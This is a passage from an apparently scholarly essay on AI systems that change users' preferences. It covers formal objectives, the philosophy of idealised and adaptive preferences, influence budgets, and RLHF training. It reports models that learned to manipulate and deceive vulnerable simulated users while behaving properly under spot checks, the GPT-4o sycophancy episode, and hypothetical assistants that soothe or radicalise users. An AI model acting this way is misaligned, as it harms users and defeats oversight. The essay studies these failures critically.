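Aneri can settle on any reasonable weights and live with the result herself, but a developer sets them for other people. The theory allows a developer to set natural Bob's weight at 0.44, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or at 0.46, which leaves him alone. If the system had many users, that small difference would decide what many of them come to believe. Pettigrew himself holds governments to a stricter standard than individuals, since his test for nudges requires approval both before and after the change.

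Asking Bob for the weights doesn't avoid the problem, because natural Bob and influenced Bob would presumably each give the other no weight. The developer would still have to decide which of them to ask.

For some decisions, an assistant could leave the weighing to the person. It could tell Aneri that police work ranks higher only if her present self gets less than five sevenths of the weight, and then let her decide. This is possible because she faces one large choice and knows it. Alice's assistant changes her through months of small reassurances, and she never faces a comparable choice during that time.

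## Idealised preferences and legitimate change

People who think Alice's assistant wronged her will usually argue that she was thinking more clearly before, or that months of soothing are the wrong way to change somebody's mind. They will rarely argue that her earlier preferences should count just because they came first. If the problem is her current judgement, a designer could look for the version of her who judges best and use that version's preferences throughout. The utility function could instead score how her preferences changed if the problem is the soothing.

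### One self whose preferences always count

The privileged objective judges every step by one chosen evaluative state, $\theta^*$, whether or not the person is ever in it:

$$U_{\text{PR}}(\xi) = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta^*}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

If a developer privileges natural Bob's preferences, the system leaves Bob alone when he arrives natural and lets him recover when he arrives influenced. It would stop showing him conspiracy content even if years of use had changed him permanently. The objectives based on inaction failed in that case, but this approach can use natural Bob's preferences even if Bob can never hold them again.

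Carroll and colleagues see nothing wrong with this objective if the chosen reward function leads to good behaviour. Choosing that function is hard, since a developer who privileges influenced Bob gets a system that shows him conspiracy content forever. The choice is easiest when the person agrees that one of their states is compromised. Carroll and colleagues include work on correcting for cognitive biases under this heading. A system that corrects for such biases might treat a doughnut bought on impulse as a lapse and follow the buyer's earlier statement that she didn't want one.

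### Judges who know everything

For harder cases, philosophers have described judges whose authority would be hard to question. In *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952), Roderick Firth proposed that calling an act right means roughly that an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows all the non-moral facts, can vividly imagine them all at once, has no personal stake or passions, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being. In Richard Brandt's later version, the observer is fully informed, imaginative, impartial and calm.

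These are moral judges, and they suit a personal assistant badly because an impartial observer cares no more about Alice than about the owner of the burger restaurant. An assistant needs an idealised Alice, but what that Alice wants for herself could also mislead it. A fully informed Alice would have no use for detective novels, because she would know how they end. Peter Railton avoided this problem in 1986 by asking what a fully informed person would want their actual, less informed self to want. The DR-MDP can represent this, because each self evaluates steps that other selves live through.

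Eliezer Yudkowsky applied a similar idea to AI in his 2004 proposal, coherent extrapolated volition. He wanted a powerful AI to act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same reasoning can apply to a single person.

The DR-MDP leaves out idealised selves such as omniscient Bob because Bob can never reach those states. Carroll and colleagues expect that including them would require even more value judgements. Developers would also have no feedback to check their guesses about what omniscient Bob wants, whereas a developer who privileges natural Bob can ask him what he thinks when he is in that state.

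A more modest choice is Alice's own reflective judgement, or what she thinks when she is rested, has the relevant facts and has taken her time. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls alignment with informed preferences a partial solution. When someone's preferences change because they have learned something, the AI can aim for what they would want if they already knew it. This doesn't work when their values change by drift, by choice or through a transforming experience, because the new preferences are no better informed than the old ones.

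### The route to the ideal

Idealisation is also a process, and its result can depend on the order of events. Suppose Taylor can't decide between cooking and teaching, and reflects by reading memoirs by cooks and teachers. If Taylor starts with the cooks, they come to care about craft, read the teachers' memoirs with that in mind, and settle on cooking. In the reverse order, Taylor comes to care about children's progress and settles on teaching. In both cases Taylor is calm and well informed, has read the same books, and would stand by the choice on further reflection. "What Taylor would want after reflection" therefore doesn't pick out a single $\theta^*$.

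More information doesn't necessarily remove the problem. David Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that a fully informed judge would need to know what each possible life is like from the inside, and that living one life can affect how another seems. Someone who has lived as an atheist can't experience unquestioning faith the way a person who has known nothing else does. We could imagine wiping the judge's memory between lives, but then we would have to decide how the judge compares them afterwards.

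Yudkowsky wanted people's wishes to guide how their preferences are extrapolated. For a single person, this gives the starting self a great deal of power over the result. Natural Bob might want to reflect by talking to historians and scientists, while influenced Bob might want ten undisturbed years with documents he believes are being hidden. An assistant that chooses Taylor's reading list has similar power, and if it also gets a higher score from one outcome, it has the same incentive to influence Taylor as under the final objective. Developers could avoid influencing the real Taylor by simulating the reflection, but the result would then depend on their model of how Taylor thinks, which can't be determined from behaviour alone.

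### Serving an ideal self can mean leaving it behind

Even with the right judge, optimising for $\theta^*$ can move the person away from it. Carroll and colleagues again use the example of Derek, who becomes an unhappy poet if the assistant serves his ambition. Being better informed might not lead him to give up that ambition, because in their version he wants to be a poet even if it won't make him happy.

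Moving away from the ideal self isn't always bad, though. Someone with insomnia might conclude, after careful thought, that she should think less about her sleep. A good therapy chatbot would help her become someone who rarely reflects on it. Penalising distance from $\theta^*$ to protect Derek would also prevent this change, so the designer needs to know which changes are bad as well as which self judges best.

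### Putting a price on change

In the DR-MDP, a self's score for a step depends on the world and the AI's action, but not on how the person changes during the step. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that a self can therefore express a view about influence only indirectly, through its scores for the actions that bring it about. They suggest letting reward functions score changes from one evaluative state to another. No new framework is needed for this, because a trajectory already records every evaluative state. A designer can write, for example,

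$$U(\xi) = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \left[ R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) - c(\theta_t, a_t, \theta_{t+1}) \right]$$

where $c$ is the cost of a change. It depends on the action too, so the same change can be free if a good argument caused it and expensive if flattery did.

Suppose turning natural Bob into influenced Bob costs $k$ points. Constant conspiracy content then totals $100H - 200 - k$ and inaction totals $10H$, so the system leaves Bob alone only if

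$$k > 90H - 200$$

The penalty must exceed 700 to deter the change over ten steps, and 8,800 over a hundred. If the interaction lasts long enough, the gains from the change will exceed any fixed penalty, so a designer who firmly objects to a change should forbid it rather than penalise it.

Either method requires a way to distinguish good changes from bad ones. Charging for every change would also penalise Bob's recovery.

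### Wanting to want something

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt distinguished people's desires from their desires about those desires. An unwilling drug addict wants the drug, but he wants his desire to stay clean to be the one that moves him. A willing addict is happy with his craving, and a "wanton" addict doesn't care which desire moves him. The economist David George applied the idea to markets in *Preference Pollution* (2001), arguing that sellers often create desires that people would rather not have. The customers want the product, so the sale looks like a success, but nobody compensates them for the unwelcome desire.

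This suggests that an AI may change a preference only if the person wants to have the new one. The rule permits therapy for a smoker who wants to stop craving cigarettes, and it protects Alice at the start, because she wanted to keep caring about her health.

Religious conversion is a harder case for the rule. According to the New Testament, Paul was persecuting Christians when he became one, and he would surely have refused the change in advance. The rule forbids helping anyone towards a faith they don't yet want to hold, or helping a believer towards doubts they don't want to have. It would even forbid giving either of them a sound argument if the AI could predict that the argument would persuade them.

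The rule can also permit too much. A gay man who grew up in a hostile church may sincerely want to lose his attraction to men. An assistant that tried to change his desires would be acting on his second-order preference, but most people would say that this second-order preference is the problem.

Second-order preferences also change, so appealing to them doesn't settle whose preferences should count. After months of soothing, Alice may no longer want to care about her health, which makes her like the willing addict. A system that follows her current second-order preferences will then keep soothing her, while one that follows her original ones will hold her to them even if she has good reasons to revise them.

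### Preferences that adapt to what is available

Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster called preferences adaptive when people unconsciously adjust them to the options they have. He contrasted this with deliberately training oneself to want what is possible, and with learning from experience. Someone who prefers the city after living in both the city and the country won't change their mind just because a cottage becomes available, but the fox might want the grapes again if somebody lowered the branch. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum for the related worry that people in oppressive circumstances may learn to want very little.

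On this view, a system should discount a preference that the person formed only because something better was out of reach. Consider a climber who loses the use of his legs. A year later, partly thanks to a therapy chatbot, he hardly thinks about mountains and loves singing in a choir. He never decided to stop wanting to climb, and he might go back to it if his legs recovered. His new preference looks adaptive by Elster's standards, but it would be cruel for the chatbot to keep reminding him of the mountains.

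Donald Bruckner's *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) argues that many such preferences are rational and worth pursuing. Bruckner's test is roughly whether the person endorses the preference on reflection. The climber passes easily. Unfortunately, what people endorse can adapt along with what they want, so Alice might pass too, as might a woman who lives where women can't get an education and says she never wanted one.

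With an AI system, it also makes sense to ask who removed the option. The chatbot didn't injure the climber, but a companion app might take up so many of a user's evenings that her friends stop calling, and she might then come to prefer the app to people. Even if she endorses this preference on reflection, the developer shouldn't count it as a success, because the app removed the alternative. This rule doesn't settle when an AI system should help a user accept a limit and when it should help them fight it, a problem therapists also face.

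### Changes a person works for

Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) is about people who try to acquire values they don't yet have. For example, a student takes a music appreciation class because she suspects classical music is valuable, though it mostly bores her. She can't fully explain why she is taking the class, because she would need to love the music already to know what is good about it. Callard calls her reasons "proleptic" because they anticipate a value she grasps only dimly. Her present motives, such as pleasing her teacher, keep her going until she can appreciate the music for herself.

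Callard distinguishes aspiration from ambition, in which a person pursues something whose value they think they already understand. Derek seems to be ambitious in this sense. If he treated poetry as an aspiration, he would expect to discover what it is worth, and might stop if he found that it wasn't for him.

As a test for AI influence, this favours changes that the person works at and partly directs. A tutor passes if it helps the student listen more closely, but an assistant fails if it quietly alters Alice's grocery order until her tastes shift, even if her new tastes are better. The test also allows the change in adults who study for a year before joining a religion, although they couldn't have said beforehand exactly what they would come to believe.

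Compulsory schooling is a difficult case because many children who end up loving mathematics never aspired to it, and their teachers had to want it for them. Cults pose the opposite problem, because recruits often work hard to acquire the group's values. Bob might do the same if he made a serious study of conspiracy theories. A designer could require the new value to be genuine, but would then have to decide which values are genuine.

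### Legitimate and illegitimate change

In the workshop paper *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Nora Ammann tries to avoid judging the values themselves. Ammann argues that human values are malleable, that some changes in them are legitimate and others aren't, and that AI systems are increasingly able to affect how they change. Developers must therefore ensure that their systems neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. A system that optimises the initial objective prevents legitimate changes when it keeps people as they were.

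For Ammann, the legitimacy of a preference change depends on how it came about, much as we can call an election fair without liking the winner. We can therefore object to how somebody came to love jazz without objecting to jazz. Ammann's proposed criterion is the degree of self-determination, meaning how far the person directs the change and can still correct its course. Someone who discovers jazz at a friend's concerts and could stop going at any time meets this criterion, but someone whose music app gradually hid everything else from them does not.

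Changes in preference can be self-determined to different degrees. Antidepressants can change what a patient enjoys and cares about without giving them reasons for the change. But the patient usually agrees to the treatment, can discuss its effects with a doctor and can usually stop taking it. Much of the self-determination comes from these arrangements rather than from the change itself. A sudden religious conversion is less self-determined, since the convert often feels that it happened to them, though they remain free to reconsider. Small children have hardly any self-determination, and we judge their upbringing partly by whether it enables them to direct later changes themselves.

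*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with chatbots, turned such ideas into working rules for identifying cases where the AI had distorted a user's value judgements. The rules count a distortion only if it is attributable to the AI's influence within that interaction. They exclude genuine moral learning, where the user reflects on the AI's view, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that the result represents their own values. They also exclude cases where the AI helps someone express values they already held.

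These rules are sensible for sorting transcripts, but they would miss the people discussed here. Influenced Bob feels his new views are authentically his. Alice changes over months, so each conversation might look free of distortion.

How long a change lasts doesn't settle whether it was legitimate either. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), researchers used persuasive chatbots to make people's moral judgements stricter or more lenient, and compared these people with a control group. They measured three times how immoral people thought certain acts were and how much punishment they wanted. Short conversations could shift moral values in the intended direction, and the shift persisted. If a developer can choose the direction of a change, its persistence is no evidence that people would have reached the new values by themselves.

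### A budget for influence

Kanwal and Tran turn several of these ideas into formal conditions on how a person changes. Their system tries to improve the person's estimated well-being over the whole trajectory, using only policies that meet these conditions. They divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments that form part of someone's identity, and abstract values.

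| Condition | What it requires | Would soothing Alice break it? |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Conflict between the layers, added up over time, stays below a limit | Not in the long run, because the conflict ends when she stops caring about her health |
| Reflective endorsement | Her final self's dissatisfaction with what happened stays below a limit | No, she is satisfied |
| Bounded influence | Her preferences stay close to a baseline | Yes, if the limits are tight enough |
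| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors in the beliefs behind her preferences are not expected to grow | Only if it misleads her |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less sure the system is of what she wants, the more it keeps her options open | Possibly, but Kanwal and Tran give no formula |

Kanwal and Tran intend inner coherence to bring everyday choices into line with deeper commitments. But their suggested measures of conflict treat the two layers symmetrically, so Alice can become coherent either by eating better or by giving up her commitment to health. The condition may also be impossible to meet, because if someone's preferences already conflict badly at the start, even doing nothing may exceed the limit on conflict. Under ParetoUD, inaction was always allowed.

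Alice's main protection is therefore bounded influence. Let $\pi_0$ be a baseline policy and $d$ a measure of distance between preferences. The gap at time $t$ is the distance between her average preferences under the system's policy and under the baseline:

$$\Delta_\theta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)$$

A policy must keep within a total budget, $B$, and a cap at each step, $\delta_{\max}$:

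$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \Delta_\theta(t) \leq B \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Delta_\theta(t) \leq \delta_{\max} \;\text{ for all } t$$

Suppose Alice's concern for her health is 80 out of 100 and would stay there without the assistant. With a cap of 5, the assistant may never take her below 75. As written, the cap limits how far she can move from her baseline, so the assistant could take her from 80 to 75 in a single day. Kanwal and Tran, however, describe it as a limit on the speed of change. To limit speed, a designer would have to restrict how much the gap can grow from one step to the next.

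The budget counts how long a change lasts as well as how large it is. With daily steps and a budget of 100, a lasting shift of 5 points uses up the budget in 20 days, and a lasting shift of 1 point does so in 100. Any permanent change, however small or welcome, eventually exceeds a fixed budget, so the designer has to decide how the budget grows with the length of the interaction.

The gap compares averages, so it can miss changes to individuals, as the constrained real-time objective did with the cyclists. If we represent natural Bob as 0 and influenced Bob as 1, a cap of 0.2 lets the system show him conspiracy content with probability 0.2 at every step.

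Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that they leave much to the designer, who must still choose the layers, the measures of conflict, dissatisfaction and distance, all the limits, the way to estimate factual error, and the baseline. They suggest that the right baseline might be a minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. They also say that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where a person's existing path involves addiction, discrimination or violence, because preserving the person's agency may then require changing them. A chatbot for treating addiction would need a larger budget for changes towards recovery than for changes away from it, so the designer has to decide what recovery is.

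### The cost of keeping people as they are

Strict limits on change are risky too, because an assistant can also do harm by holding people back. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) study this with a mathematical model of people whose assistants learn their values from past behaviour. Each person learns from their surroundings at rate $w$. The assistant pulls them towards its picture of their values with strength $\alpha$ and updates that picture at rate $\lambda$. Tomašev and colleagues call $\alpha$ "alignment strength", although it measures the assistant's influence on the person.

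Suppose the values that suit society's conditions move at a constant speed $v$. In the long run everything moves at that speed, but the assistant's picture trails the person by $v/\lambda$, and the person trails society by

$$\frac{v}{w}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)$$

With the default settings ($\alpha = \lambda = 0.1$ and $w = 0.05$) and no influence from other people, a person ends up 40 steps behind, compared with 20 without the assistant's pull. Tomašev and colleagues prove that the combined error of person and assistant rises with every increase in $\alpha$, so a pull of any fixed strength adds to that error.

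People may not notice the delay, because the gap between them and the assistant's model of them is $v/\lambda$ however strongly the assistant influences them. The assistant therefore always seems to know them equally well. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. In one simulation of a sudden, extreme change in conditions, a population with weak assistants ($\alpha = 0.1$) recovered quickly, while one with strong assistants ($\alpha = 0.5$) failed to recover and kept using the assistants.

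The effect is larger if society's norms depend on what people value. If institutions respond to people as fast as people learn from their surroundings, norms move at half the speed that outside conditions alone would produce, or at a third of it with the assistants' pull at its default strength.

The argument against freezing values is convincing if society is moving in the right direction, as the model assumes. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that the model can't distinguish healthy change from harmful change, such as an erosion of human rights that an assistant might prevent by holding people to their old values. Their remedy is for the assistant to influence people less when their values are far from the ones that suit current conditions. The assistant would need to know which values those are, so the designer would again have to choose a privileged standard or find a proxy for one.

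An assistant that holds people back is causing a gradual form of lock-in, which a bounded influence condition with a no-assistant baseline would limit.

### The ideal of a good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think it is a mistake to look for the right set of preferences. They argue that people construct their preferences from values and reasons, so preferences are evidence of what matters to someone rather than the final standard. They also argue that weighing a person's selves at different times doesn't help, because it ignores the practical unity that makes someone a person rather than a series of moments. They find ideal observers and extrapolated volition too abstract to put into practice.

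One proposal is to align a general-purpose assistant with the ideal of a good assistant, much as we judge a doctor or a teacher by the standards of their role. Such an assistant admits when it is unsure what a person wants. When a choice is hard, it helps the person make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is best. It can give the person's values priority over an immediate request, and it lets those values change through acceptable kinds of exploration, reflection, choice or even drift, without manipulating or restricting them.

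This describes how most people would want Alice's assistant to behave, but it still relies on the word "acceptable" to distinguish drift from soothing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues refer to Ammann's work here, and they expect society to decide collectively what good assistance involves. Their proposal therefore still requires a value judgement, but it changes who makes it and lets people argue about conduct they can recognise instead of the weights in a formula.

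It also suggests that, even without a complete theory, an assistant could tell Alice a few weeks after her first instruction that she seems to be worrying less about her health, explain what it may have done to cause this, and ask whether she is glad. Asking this early matters because she might still care enough to object, whereas after six months of soothing she would probably say yes.

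## Whose preferences current training methods and published policies follow

Few developers have chosen deliberately among these objectives. They usually collect feedback from people, fit one reward function to it and train the system to score well on that function, as if those people's preferences never changed. But feedback reflects what people prefer when they give it, so the system follows the preferences those people had at that time.

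### Three ways to collect Bob's feedback

Carroll and colleagues consider feedback that people give during an interaction, after it, or from a fixed standpoint. Suppose the system shows Bob conspiracy content twice, so that he is natural at the first step and influenced from then on. A developer who wants a score for each step could get any of these:

| When Bob gives his scores | First step | Second step | Resulting objective |
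|---|---|---|---|
| During each step | −100 | +100 | real-time |
| After the interaction | +100 | +100 | final |
| From a fixed standpoint (here natural Bob's) | −100 | −100 | privileged |

In each case the developer fits an ordinary reward function, $\hat{R}$, that makes no mention of evaluative states. If it fits the data well, it nevertheless equals

$$\hat{R}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) = \begin{cases} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) & \text{for feedback during each step} \\ R_{\theta_H}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) & \text{for feedback afterwards} \\ R_{\theta^*}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) & \text{for feedback from a fixed standpoint} \end{cases}$$

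A system that maximises the sum of $\hat{R}$ then has the objective in the last column of the table, although nobody chose it. If Bob states his preferences before the interaction and the developer scores every step by them, the system has the initial objective.

This correspondence depends on three assumptions. What the system observes has to reveal the person's evaluative state. People have to change in the same way in response to the same actions, so that data from one user applies to another. Training has to cover the states that later users will arrive in. The first assumption is plausible for a feed that stores years of likes and comments from the person it serves, but much less so for a chatbot that learns from paid annotators, about whom it usually has no information.

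If the system can't tell natural Bob from influenced Bob, it learns an average of their scores. If it gets equal numbers of ratings from people in each state, conspiracy content averages 0 and doing nothing averages −45, so the system shows the content to everyone, even if it looks only one step ahead. It would do nothing only if people in the natural state supplied more than about 65% of the ratings, and each person it influences makes that less likely in the next round of data. If people chose between the two actions instead of scoring them, the strength of their feelings would hardly matter, and the system would follow the larger group's preference.

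Carroll and colleagues describe such a blend as a privileged objective, whose privileged self may be one that no person could ever be. They cite a 2023 result that standard chatbot training combines different people's preferences as the Borda count does, a voting rule that gives an option a point for each alternative a voter ranks below it. They doubt that a blend nobody designed would weigh people's selves correctly, so they think their mapping, which they offer as an informal sketch, probably makes current methods look better than they are.

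### Matching the methods to objectives

With those assumptions in place, the common methods of 2024 correspond roughly to these objectives:

| Method | Whose judgement counts | Closest objective |
|---|---|---|
| A feed maximises clicks or viewing over a long session | The user's at each moment | real-time |
| A feed picks whatever the user is most likely to click next | The user's now | myopic |
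| A chatbot learns from comparisons of finished answers, and each word is a step | The annotator's after reading | final |
| The same chatbot, but each reply is a step | The annotator's, for one reply only | myopic |
| A chatbot learns over whole conversations from a rating of each reply | The user's at each reply | real-time |
| A chatbot learns over whole conversations from one rating at the end | The user's at the end | final |
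| A developer learns the user's preferences once, and the system then optimises them over many conversations | The user's at the start | initial |
| A developer corrects the feedback for known biases | That of a self without the biases | privileged |

The chatbot that learns from finished answers has two entries because the label depends on what counts as a step. It is trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If each word is a step, every word can affect the annotator's opinion at the end of the answer, and only that final opinion counts. The chatbot can improve it by flattering the annotator, sounding authoritative or leaving out awkward facts. If each reply is a step, the training optimises only one step ahead,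 so the chatbot gains nothing by changing Alice today to please her next month.

Both descriptions are right because they concern different kinds of influence. Training pushes a model to win over the reader within one answer, as the final objective describes, but not to reshape a user over many conversations, which is why the myopic objective also fits. When annotators rate other people's conversations, the direct incentive is to influence the annotators, and the effect on users depends on whether the same tricks work on them.

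In 2024, Carroll and colleagues knew of no common practice of training chatbots on live user ratings over whole conversations. But they pointed out that the means already existed, since ChatGPT had thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and early versions of Claude sometimes asked users to choose between two replies. Using those ratings to train on one reply at a time keeps the myopic objective but changes whose approval counts. Training on their sum over a conversation would give the chatbot the real-time objective, which would reward it for making its users easier to please.

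### Training on users' approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models by reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users, in settings such as therapy chats and booking assistance. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get better ratings. When only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate those users while behaving properly with everyone else.

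This is a harmful use of the assumption that observations reveal a person's state. It also makes the problem hard to detect, because even if a model manipulates every vulnerable user, a random check of 50 conversations has more than a one in three chance of including none of those users. Adding safety training, or using another model to filter out bad replies, helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. The users were simulated, so the experiment shows that this kind of training can produce manipulation but doesn't measure how often real users would be affected.

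A few months later, OpenAI had a milder version of the problem with real users. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. Its responses flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how the company trained the model. The model first learned from examples of good answers. It then wrote its own, which OpenAI scored using reward signals for whether they were correct, helpful, safe, in line with the company's written policy, and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users.

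Training of this kind doesn't fit a single row of the table. Users' ratings express what people think of a reply when they read it, whereas a check against written policy uses the fixed standpoint of the people who wrote the policy. The weights on the signals decide which of these wins when they disagree. As an illustration, suppose Alice asks whether a burger every night would really hurt her. A frank answer scores 8 by the policy and 5 with users, and a soothing one scores 4 and 9. If users' approval has weight $w$ and the policy has the rest, the totals are

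$$8(1-w) + 5w = 8 - 3w \qquad \text{and} \qquad 4(1-w) + 9w = 4 + 5w$$

Training favours the soothing answer once $w$ exceeds one half. Raising $w$ from 0.45 to 0.55 would therefore switch training to that answer, even though nobody had decided that soothing people was a good idea.

OpenAI's explanation is similar. It had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including the user ratings, better use of memory and fresher data. It believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the ratings probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI called this an early assessment, and it didn't separate the effect of the ratings from the effects of the other changes. The episode is therefore good evidence that a mixture of signals can make a model more sycophantic, but weaker evidence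 that thumbs-up ratings alone would do so.

Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers, whose job was to judge the model against the company's stated values, said that it felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update based on the users' response. But the user trial measured the same kind of momentary approval that the new reward signal had trained the model to seek, so the model was likely to pass. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28, and has since said that it will block a release over concerns about a model's behaviour even when user trials go well.

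In a shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. A longer horizon can stop a system from favouring clickbait, but this objective also resembles the one that led Alice's assistant to soothe her. If OpenAI asks people after months of use whether they are satisfied, the chatbot will have had months to influence their answers. OpenAI hasn't explained in these accounts how it would measure long-term satisfaction, and the outcome depends heavily on that choice.

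OpenAI has continued to adjust its models in response to users since then. In January 2026 it shortened one model's thinking time because it had observed that users prefer faster answers. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant directly reflected user feedback on tone and conversational flow. Another update two weeks later reduced clickbait-like teasers at the end of replies, such as "You'll never believe…". These changes follow what people want as they use the product, but OpenAI doesn't say in the notes whether users' ratings served as a reward in training or only guided its staff.

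### Benchmarks that count the latest preference as correct

Researchers also take a position on changing preferences when they decide which test answers are correct. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI models keep track of what a user wants over six months of conversation. In its leading example, a user enjoys Socratic philosophical discussion. She then becomes a chief executive and starts to prefer direct advice, but never says so. When she later asks whether it is better to be respected or liked, the correct reply is direct, and a Socratic reply is one of the wrong options.

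The test has 4,245 such questions about 360 simulated users, each with a history of about 4,300 conversational turns. Li and colleagues evaluated 25 models, and the best, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% correctly. Ten scored below the 20% expected from guessing, partly because the researchers kept only questions that five models had all answered wrongly without the history. When a preference had changed, every model chose the outdated option more often than if its errors had been spread evenly among the wrong options. For two of the newest models, removing the irrelevant conversations didn't help, but adding one sentence stating the change raised accuracy by 11 to 22 percentage points. Those models evidently had trouble working out that a preference had changed, rather than finding what the user had said.

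Li and colleagues define the best reply as the one that scores highest under the user's current state. For a single reply, this is the myopic objective. A developer who used the same scores to train a chatbot over long conversations would get the real-time objective. The definition is reasonable in their setting because the changes are caused by life events, such as a new job, and not by the assistant. The user would have the same preferences without the assistant, so the same reply is also best under the natural shifts objective. For someone like Alice, the two objectives can favour different replies, and a high score on this test would not show how a model should treat preferences it helped to create.

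To make the simulated changes realistic, Li and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks. Participants rated six of their own preferences before a planned new experience and again two weeks later. After 17.5% of these experiences, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. The study compared people only with their own earlier ratings, so this figure may include some of the noise seen when people answered the same questions about kidney patients twice. But it suggests that people who use an assistant for years would change many preferences for reasons unrelated to the assistant.

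*Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (Dey, Das and colleagues, 2026) allows more than one acceptable way to respond to a change in preference. In its example, a user tells the assistant that she likes savoury food. In later conversations she talks about trying local bakeries, and then about a sweet food she now enjoys. Her old preference is at first established, then uncertain, then revised. The researchers showed annotators 500 dialogues in five languages and asked which kind of reply they preferred. The table gives the share of choices for each kind.

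| What the assistant does | Established | Uncertain | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts on the old preference | 90.4% | 8.5% | 6.2% |
| Asks for missing information | 2.4% | 27.0% | 20.0% |
| Checks whether the preference still holds | 2.0% | 28.4% | 24.6% |
| Offers options without committing | 4.0% | 26.6% | 23.0% |
| Switches to the new preference | 1.2% | 9.5% | 26.2% |

Dey and colleagues derived the rules for their benchmark from these choices. Acting on a preference that the user has since revised counts as wrong, while switching to the new one, checking, asking and offering options all count as right. Even when a preference had clearly changed, the annotators chose one of the more tentative replies about two thirds of the time. The eight models in the study were much less tentative. When they wrote their own replies, they took an acceptable approach 83% of the time for established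 preferences, but only 37% for uncertain ones and 48% for revised ones. They did better at choosing an acceptable reply from a list, which they managed more than 80% of the time for all three kinds of preference.

Under the same rules, if Alice's request for fast food counts as revising her earlier instruction, an assistant that refuses is wrong and one that orders the burger without asking is right. An assistant that first asks whether she wants to drop her rule is also right, and asking allows for the possibility that she is only hungry. These verdicts depend on the label "revised", which Dey and colleagues apply when newer evidence supersedes older evidence, an idea they take from theories of how to update beliefs. That suits a user whose tastes have changed, but Alice gave her instruction specifically to stop a later request from superseding it.

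Developers can also use benchmarks like these to train models. Dey and colleagues then rewarded models for choosing the strategies that annotators preferred. This narrowed the remaining gap in how acceptable the models' replies were to new kinds of users by a third. A developer who trains a model this way adopts the annotators' view of when an earlier preference no longer applies.

### The written policies of Anthropic and OpenAI

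The developers of the leading chatbots have also published long descriptions of how their models should behave, and they use these in training. A reward based on such a document represents its authors' fixed standpoint. But the authors tell the model to serve the user, so we can still ask which version of the user they mean.

In *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the company Anthropic asks its Claude models to attend to a user's immediate desires and deeper goals, respect the user's right to make decisions about their own life, and give weight to their long-term flourishing. It rejects products that serve people's short-term interests to their long-term detriment, and wants Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is. It accepts reliance on Claude that a person "would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for a piece of code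 may not want to learn to write it, so their reliance can be acceptable, but this changes if they have said they want to improve their skills.

These passages refer to different versions of the user. The user as they are now has the right to decide. A stated wish to improve is an earlier preference, which Claude should remember when the user later asks for a shortcut. Reflective endorsement is a privileged standard that the user may never apply. Askell and colleagues also hope that people will leave their conversations with Claude feeling better off. Taken alone, that hope is close to the final objective, and influenced Bob and soothed Alice would both say they felt better off.

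Askell and colleagues acknowledge that these aims can conflict, and they generally prefer good judgement to fixed rules. They say Claude can draw on what people have long thought it means to be a good presence in another person's life, rather than impose its own idea of what is good for someone. They describe flattery, manipulation and encouraging isolation as corrosive, and paternalism and moralising as disrespectful. This approach resembles the ideal of a good assistant discussed earlier, because the assistant's conduct matters as well as the user's satisfaction, but it doesn't determine how much weight each consideration gets.

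OpenAI relies more on a ranking of instructions. In its *Model Spec* (2025), rules that nobody can override come first, followed by instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, and then by default guidelines. The spec includes many defaults that users can change. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's own goal, which it doesn't want models to pursue independently. OpenAI prefers models to follow the ranking, even when some people would disagree with the result, because it values people's autonomy and intellectual freedom.

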